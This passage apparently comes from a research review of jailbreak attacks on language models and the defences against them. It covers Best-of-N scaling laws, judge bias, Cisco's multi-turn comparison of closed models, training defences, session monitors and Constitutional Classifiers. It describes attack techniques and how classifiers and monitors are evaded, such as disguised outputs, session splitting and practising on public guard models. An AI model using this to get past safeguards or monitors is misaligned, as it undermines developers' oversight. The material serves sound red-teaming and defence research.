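A tester can rarely afford as many attempts as a determined attacker, so it would be useful to predict the rest of the curve from its beginning. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found a pattern that seemed to allow this. Their program scrambles letters, changes capitals and adds typing errors at random, and sends one variant after another until a reply passes the judge. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 159 HarmBench requests sent once without changes succeeded 0.6% of the time. The success rate was 41% with 100 variants and 78% with 10,000. These models are now history, but the curve is still instructive. On most of the models it followed

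$$-\ln(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. (The scaling law for many-shot jailbreaking has a similar form, but there $n$ counts examples within one prompt.) The two larger figures for Claude imply that $b$ is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts $-\ln(\text{ASR})$ nearly in half. The formula then puts the success rate after 1,000 attempts at about 62%. All three percentages describe the same attack on the same model.

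Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. They also read every reply that the judge had flagged, which matters more as the number of attempts grows.

#### Why a power law

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* confirms that individual requests follow this exponential pattern and attributes the power law to differences between requests.

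After $N$ attempts, the program has probably broken most requests whose chance $p$ of success per attempt is well above $1/N$, and few of those whose chance is well below it. The share still unbroken is therefore roughly the share with $p < 1/N$. If the share of requests with $p$ below some small value $x$ is proportional to $x^b$, then the unbroken share is proportional to $N^{-b}$, a power law. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the unbroken share follows a power law at large $N$ if and only if there is such a long tail of very hard requests.

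That also explains why success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. The attack broke every request within its budget, so there was no tail of very hard ones. The same explanation suggests that forecasts would be better if they estimated how difficulty is distributed and calculated the curve from that. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve.

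#### How far to trust the forecast

The result then depends on requests so hard that a short test never breaks them, and such a test provides little information about them. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the power law is only an approximation. The paper borrows a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which a reply has to get over a barrier by chance to become harmful. Barrier heights follow a bell curve across requests, so extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent $b$ keeps rising as attempts accumulate.

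In measurements on 400 AdvBench requests, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli fitted several formulas to data from at most 100 attempts and used them to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. The power law's predictions were off by a factor of between 1.4 and 20, depending on the model and the judge, and the trap model's by a factor of at most about 1.2.

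This contradicts Hughes and colleagues' success less than it might seem to. They extrapolated over a factor of ten at most, not a hundred. Their forecasts were also consistently too low for the models that proved easiest to break, as you would expect if the exponent was rising.

A second problem is that the benchmark has a limited number of requests. Once the program has succeeded on nearly all of them, the curve depends on the single hardest request, and the chance of failing on one request falls exponentially as the budget grows. An apparent acceleration at large budgets may therefore mean only that few unbroken requests remain. When Biroli took smaller subsets of the 400 requests, the acceleration came earlier. This could explain the Llama 3 8B result.

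The evidence for the trap model also has weaknesses. The models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, not to the text. In a blind check of answers from one model, a person found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier. The main conclusion still held when Biroli switched to the stricter judge. Extrapolating by a factor of ten looks defensible, but a straight line doesn't seem enough to justify extrapolating by a factor of a hundred.

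### Comparing models

Using the same attack, budget and judge on two models still doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may read one model's answers better than the other's. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge passes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are both broken 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. For one model it passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures, and the measured rate is 60%. For the other it passes 76% and 16%, and the measured rate is 46%. The 14-point difference in "safety" comes entirely from the judge.

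#### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

The largest recent comparison of closed models comes from Cisco, whose researchers tested 15 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report results for 30,090 single-turn prompts, 2,006 per model, and for 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. Single-turn success ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% and multi-turn success from 7.89% to 88.30%. The order of the models changed a good deal. A few of them show how:

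| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Independent single tries that would give the multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | Fewer than 1 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | Fewer than 1 |

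Amazon's Nova 2 Lite is far more vulnerable than GPT-5.4 when judged by single prompts, but the least vulnerable of all 15 models when judged by conversations. Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results are no substitute for multi-turn ones, and that is good advice for anyone choosing a model.

It is less clear that the conversations themselves caused the higher success rates, because a multi-turn attack can adapt over several messages while a single-turn attack gets only one. The last column of the table uses the formula for repeated attempts to roughly estimate how many single-turn attempts might have produced the same rates without any conversation. The estimates range from two to ten.

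The goals don't appear to have been matched either. Cisco's team sorted the single-turn prompts by content types such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories include murder, bomb threats and getting the model to reveal its instructions. Many of the single-turn prompts already used jailbreak techniques such as impersonation, and the team had deliberately included prompts with high success rates. Attack success rates against the Nova models were 26 to 35 points lower in the multi-turn test. Extra messages can hardly explain that drop, so it is the best evidence that the tests differed in something other than the number of turns.

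Comparisons between models within the multi-turn test are more reliable, because Cisco used the same test program and prompt sets for every model. The cleanest comparison is between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, where turning on reasoning cut the attack success rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. Even there, a judge might not score the two versions' answers consistently. Conley and Chang used Cisco's existing verdicts and did not judge the answers again.

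Small differences in multi-turn success rate mean little. The rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, and each model faced about 466 attacks, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points at a rate of 12%. But these attacks were grouped into about 97 conversations per model. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the real margin is larger, up to about 6.5 points. Six of the models, four from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, scored between 11.2% and 13.5%, and their order could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68% is clearly higher.

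Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary, it argues that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as runtime guardrails and monitoring, and says the findings are designed to inform products like its own Cisco AI Defense. That interest is no reason to disbelieve the figures, and Cisco acknowledges in the full report that the prompts were selected to be difficult and that the rates don't estimate real-world risk. But it does make it worth having a group with no product to sell repeat the test on matched goals.

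### What a comparable result must state

The recommendations in these studies overlap heavily. For another researcher to be able to compare a success rate with their own, it has to come with:

- The unit (behaviours, prompts or attacks) and the rule for success, including whether one success among many tries is enough and whether an incomplete answer counts.
- The list of behaviours, with an explanation of how the researchers selected them.
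- The full budget: turns, retries, restarts and calls to the target, calls to other models, and the rule for stopping. A curve of success against budget is better than one figure.
- The target's exact version and settings, including its temperature, its standing instructions and whether reasoning was on.
- The judge's exact version and instructions, whether it also guided the attack, and how it chose among several answers. Its error rates should come from answers that people have labeled, separately for each target and each attack.
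- The success rate of the plain request, both asked once and repeated with the same budget.
- The margin of error and, where the researchers can afford it, the variation between complete reruns.

A report on an attack tested on requests for the secrets of 159 magic tricks might then read as follows, with invented numbers. In one run of at most five turns and ten messages per trick, with no restarts, the attack got a complete explanation of 95 tricks (60%, plus or minus 8 points). Sending the plain request ten times per trick got a complete explanation of 20 (13%). People checked 100 of the answers and found that the judge wrongly counted four of the 60 failures as successes and three of the 40 successes as failures.

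If a second attack succeeded 107 times under the same conditions, a reader still couldn't tell whether it was better or just luckier. Both groups would have to publish which attempts succeeded for the reader to judge.

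## Defences and what they change

A developer can train a model to resist attacks, change the text that reaches it, or add a separate system that checks its inputs and outputs. Many-shot prompts are a good place to start because their scaling law shows whether a defence stops the attack or only forces the attacker to write a longer prompt.

### Training against shots

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raises the power law's intercept but leaves its exponent unchanged, so a longer prompt still works. This held for both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning.

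"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also tested training aimed at the attack itself. The researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful shots, then tested it on prompts with up to 30. A harmful answer became less likely when the prompt had no shots, but adding shots raised its likelihood about as quickly as before. Reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0 gave the same result, even when many-shot prompts made up half of the training mix.

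After the fine-tuning, shots with harmless answers no longer made a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the model already gave one by default. But the fine-tuning did not teach the model to ignore a pattern of bad behaviour.

Adding text to the prompt takes less work than training the model. On requests for help with deception, a 205-shot attack on Claude 2.0 succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt reduced this only to 54%, although the same kind of defence had completely stopped a different attack on Llama 2. Putting a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. One possible reason is that refusal examples have to outweigh the 205 examples of compliance, whereas a warning is an instruction, so its effect doesn't depend on outnumbering them. Anil and colleagues note that someone still has to measure how the warning affects ordinary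 use. A model given such a warning around every long document might start refusing harmless ones.

### A study that flattened the curve

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Its two authors, one of whom had worked on the original study, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

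They combined this with input sanitization, in which the company hosting the model removes the special "user" and "assistant" markers from anything a customer types. An attacker can invent other labels instead, so half of the attacks in the training data used invented ones.

The researchers tested the model on four sets of requests, two of which it had not seen in training. Two language models judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table shows the average share of inappropriate replies for the longest prompts tested, which had 48 shots (28 in the third harmful set).

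| Test set | No defence | Sanitization | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, seen type | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, new set | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Sanitization alone was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults. The researchers suspect that sanitization worked partly because the 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to recognise that invented labels mark a conversation. A more capable model might recognise this.

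Fine-tuning also changed the slope, something Anil and colleagues had tried and failed to do. On three of the four sets, extra shots no longer made the harmful answer more probable. On the first set they still did, but less than with sanitization alone. The researchers attribute this to the invented labels in their training data, because a model trained without those labels did not generalise beyond its training set.

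Prompt length could be another reason for the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten shots and tested on up to 30, so they measured how well the defence extended to longer prompts than those in training. The later study trained on attacks of up to 49 or 65 shots and tested on no more than 48. A flat curve within that range is an improvement, but it is weak evidence that the defence works against prompts with several hundred shots.

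From the remaining slope on the first set, the researchers estimate that harmful answers would return at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the 8,192-token window they give for the model, but Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of about 128,000 tokens, so an attack of the projected length would fit easily.

#### What the training cost

The fine-tuned model could still learn from examples, at least on the one task that tested this. Given only examples, it converted strings of ones and zeros into the words "odds" and "evens" as well as the original model did. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous, and its score on a standard test of conversation hardly changed (7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85).

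Long, harmless chats were a partial exception. In side-by-side comparisons, the two judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20% of the time. They found nothing inappropriate in either. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists, so the loss may be stylistic. Fine-tuning on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations might prevent it.

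The researchers also tried adjusting the model's internal activations to mark which text came from the user, but this either did nothing or disrupted normal replies. Training the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful answers flattened the curve very well, but they abandoned this method because the model might have learned to give such answers itself.

### Training on attack conversations

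The same approach applies to real conversations. A developer runs an automated attack, replaces the harmful replies it obtained with refusals, and trains the model on the results. SafeMTData, released with ActorAttack, is an early such collection. The much larger XGuard-Train, which accompanies *X-Teaming*, contains 30,000 conversations built from 10,000 harmful requests.

The XGuard-Train paper trained two small models on ordinary instructions, either alone or mixed with one of the two collections. It then attacked each version with X-Teaming and ActorAttack.

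| Model and added training data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 80.5% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SafeMTData | 93.7%* | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XGuard-Train | 52.2%* | 18.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% |

The asterisks mark a larger attack budget of up to 50 plans and ten turns. The paper's text gives lower rates for the same two Llama models, 49.1% and 22.6%, apparently for the ordinary budget. If so, a defence that looks strong at the ordinary budget can let through more than twice as many attacks at the larger one.

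The Qwen results are easier to compare because none is marked with an asterisk. Each dataset mainly protected against the attack used to generate it. SafeMTData more than halved ActorAttack's success rate but barely changed X-Teaming's, while XGuard-Train nearly halved X-Teaming's but barely changed ActorAttack's. On Llama, XGuard-Train helped against both attacks.

Some protection carries over to other attacks. Training the older Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData reduced Crescendo's success rate from 60% to 12%, but X-Teaming still succeeded 91.8% of the time. In a separate test on the same trained model, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 19.5% with a limit of two turns to 92.7% with a limit of eight, so a defence tested only on short conversations could look far better than it is.

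The side effects varied between models. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses when it should, XGuard-Train raised Llama's error rate from 24.0% to 28.0% but lowered Qwen's from 34.9% to 27.8%. SafeMTData cut Qwen's score on school mathematics problems from 70% to 33%, while XGuard-Train cut it only to 63%. Llama's mathematics score hardly changed with either dataset.

#### Teaching a model to assess the conversation

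Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRACE* that training on attack transcripts teaches a model to recognise conversations that resemble those transcripts, rather than to work out where a conversation is heading. A model trained on many attacks involving poisons may refuse a novelist who asks a series of questions about them. Their version of Llama 3.1 8B writes a short assessment before every reply. It lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of professional authority, then makes the best case for both an innocent and a harmful explanation and scores each.

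The model uses this to rate the risk from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3 and refuses at 4 or 5. In the conversation about the vanishing coin, the innocent explanation might be that the user is interested in stage history, and the harmful one that the user is gradually working towards the secret. The model would probably give the first question a 1, but it might give a 4 to a request for the exact grip after several turns on hands and sleeves.

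The training data consisted of 4,000 attack conversations from five methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example assessments for the Llama model to imitate. A reinforcement learning stage then rewarded accurate ratings and penalised rating a risk one point too low twice as heavily as rating it one point too high.

With the defence, the average success rate over seven attacks was 14.5%, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model and 31.4% for the best of six other defences. The model also answered 93.3% of harmless requests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, which is good for a small model. Five of the seven attacks had supplied training conversations, so the results for the other two, Foot-in-the-Door and an attack based on analogies, are a better guide than the average to how the model would cope with a new attack.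 The defence also requires the model to write an assessment before every reply, even to harmless requests.

### How much of the traffic a monitor reads

A monitor is a system that watches a deployed model and can block a reply or alert someone. It differs from a benchmark's judge because it has to decide while the attack is going on, usually without knowing the attacker's goal. Li and colleagues distinguish monitors by how much they can read:

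| Scope | What the monitor reads | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | The current message and reply | An openly harmful request or answer |
| One session | A whole conversation | Gradual escalation, or a goal divided into innocent-looking questions |
| Linked sessions | Several conversations or branches together | A coordinated search across branches, or a goal divided between separate conversations |

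Detecting escalation and refinement, two of the four categories in the taxonomy, usually requires monitoring whole sessions, while detecting branching and session splitting requires linking sessions. Many-shot prompts fall outside the taxonomy. The attacker sends the whole prompt in one turn, so a monitor that checks one turn at a time would cover all of it.

Li and colleagues conclude that checking single turns is structurally insufficient. This is true if the monitor has to recognise the attacker's intention from innocent early questions, but most escalation attacks end with a harmful answer, which a monitor could block without knowing how the conversation reached it. The argument is much stronger for session splitting, where no single answer need be harmful. However, their experiments cover only escalation and refinement, and they discuss branches and linked sessions without testing them.

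A monitor with a wider scope need not wait until the conversation is over. Li and colleagues suggest that it could update its risk estimate after each turn and call for closer review once the estimate passes a threshold. They want tests to measure how early the monitor does this and how stable its decision is, as well as whether it is eventually right.

#### Cost and privacy

Reading a whole session raises few new privacy questions, because the model itself already has to read the conversation to answer. The main cost is computation. If a conversation has 20 turns of 500 tokens each, reading each turn once takes 10,000 tokens. Rereading the full history after every turn takes

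$$500 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 20) = 105{,}000$$

tokens. Storing the results of earlier computation avoids much of this repetition.

Linking sessions is a much bigger step, because the company has to keep conversations after they end, connect them to a person or account, and examine them together. It would be reading the records of many people who asked about both coins and tailoring for unrelated reasons. An attacker could also use several accounts, which would push the company to collect more information about who its customers are. And a company can't link conversations it has deleted, or those that take place on a customer's own computer.

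False alarms add to the problem because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million customers split a harmful goal across sessions, and a monitor catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 innocent people, or about 11 for every attacker it caught. Limiting such monitoring to a few very dangerous subjects would affect fewer people and keep less data, though the company would still need a way to identify conversations about those subjects.

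### Separate classifiers

A classifier is a model used only to detect text that belongs to a forbidden category. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built mainly to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's input. Another updates its estimate of the reply's harm after the model generates each token, and can stop the reply partway through.

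The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, it might allow questions about household products but forbid ones about obtaining restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model used the list to write example requests and answers. Other programs translated and reworded these examples and combined them with known jailbreaks, including multi-turn and long-prompt attacks. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can revise the list and generate new training data.

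Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would work on nearly all questions in the field. About 183 actively took part, and the company estimates that they spent about 4,700 hours in total. Their approaches included gradual conversations and few-shot prompts. None of the 113 reports they submitted described an attack that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. The most successful attacks mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading.

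That version would have been unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper, less strict version focused on chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of a large collection of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Those headline figures describe two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict one, whereas the researchers tested the usable one on a fixed set of attacks that could not adapt to it. The set included some types of attack that they had not used in training, which makes this test more convincing, but a determined person might still have found an attack that the set lacked.

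#### Reading replies in context

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next versions of these classifiers. Further testing had shown that attackers could disguise harmful material to look innocent to a classifier that read only one side of the exchange. The disguises also carried a severe jailbreak tax. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another.

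The solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation before it. In Li and colleagues' terms, this widens the monitor's scope to one session. The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the older pair, so the researchers then added a first classifier that needs less compute. It reads every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total.

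The final version replaces that first classifier with a linear probe. The probe's score is a weighted sum, with learned weights, of the activations that the protected model already produces while writing its reply. For a 27-billion-parameter model, computing this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines their scores. The combination works well partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

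Paid testers attacked all four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Compute (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
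| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large reduction in computation did not require more refusals. The exchange classifier refused less ordinary traffic than the older pair, so reading more of the conversation seems to help recognise innocent requests as well as harmful ones. The final system ran on real traffic for a month without blocking anything, and would have refused about one query in 2,000.

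The ranking by robustness is much less certain because the counts are small. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the older pair, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate. This pooled result is better evidence that reading replies in context helps, though the questions and payments also changed between tests.

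No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

These classifiers also cover only the subjects in their constitution. A system that blocks weapons information won't stop an attack that asks for harassment or copyrighted text, so it could greatly reduce the most serious risks while barely changing the attack success rate on HarmBench. The classifiers evaluate each exchange only within its own conversation, which leaves session splitting largely unsolved.

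### Why a separate safeguard may limit transfer

An attacker who develops a prompt on an open-weight model learns how to make that model comply. If similar representations help the prompt work on another model, a safeguard that processes the text differently could still stop it. The attack now has to get past both:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{classifier misses it} \mid \text{model complies}).$$

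If a prompt would make the second model comply 40% of the time and the classifier misses 5% of the resulting answers, the success rate is 2%. The attacker also can't practise against the classifier in private, and each attempt on the real system gives the company a chance to notice.

No experiment here measures this effect directly. A fair test would replay the same prompts on several models with and without a classifier. The benefit would be smaller if the classifier shared the protected model's weaknesses, which is possible when a developer builds both from the same family of models. A probe depends even more closely on the protected model, since it reads that model's activations.

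A shared classifier could make some attacks transfer better. Cunningham and colleagues believe that a guarded system's robustness depends much more on the classifier than on the model behind it. If so, an attack that defeats the classifier might work on all the models it protects, however different they are. The risk would be greatest with a publicly available guard model, because an attacker could download it and practise on it first.
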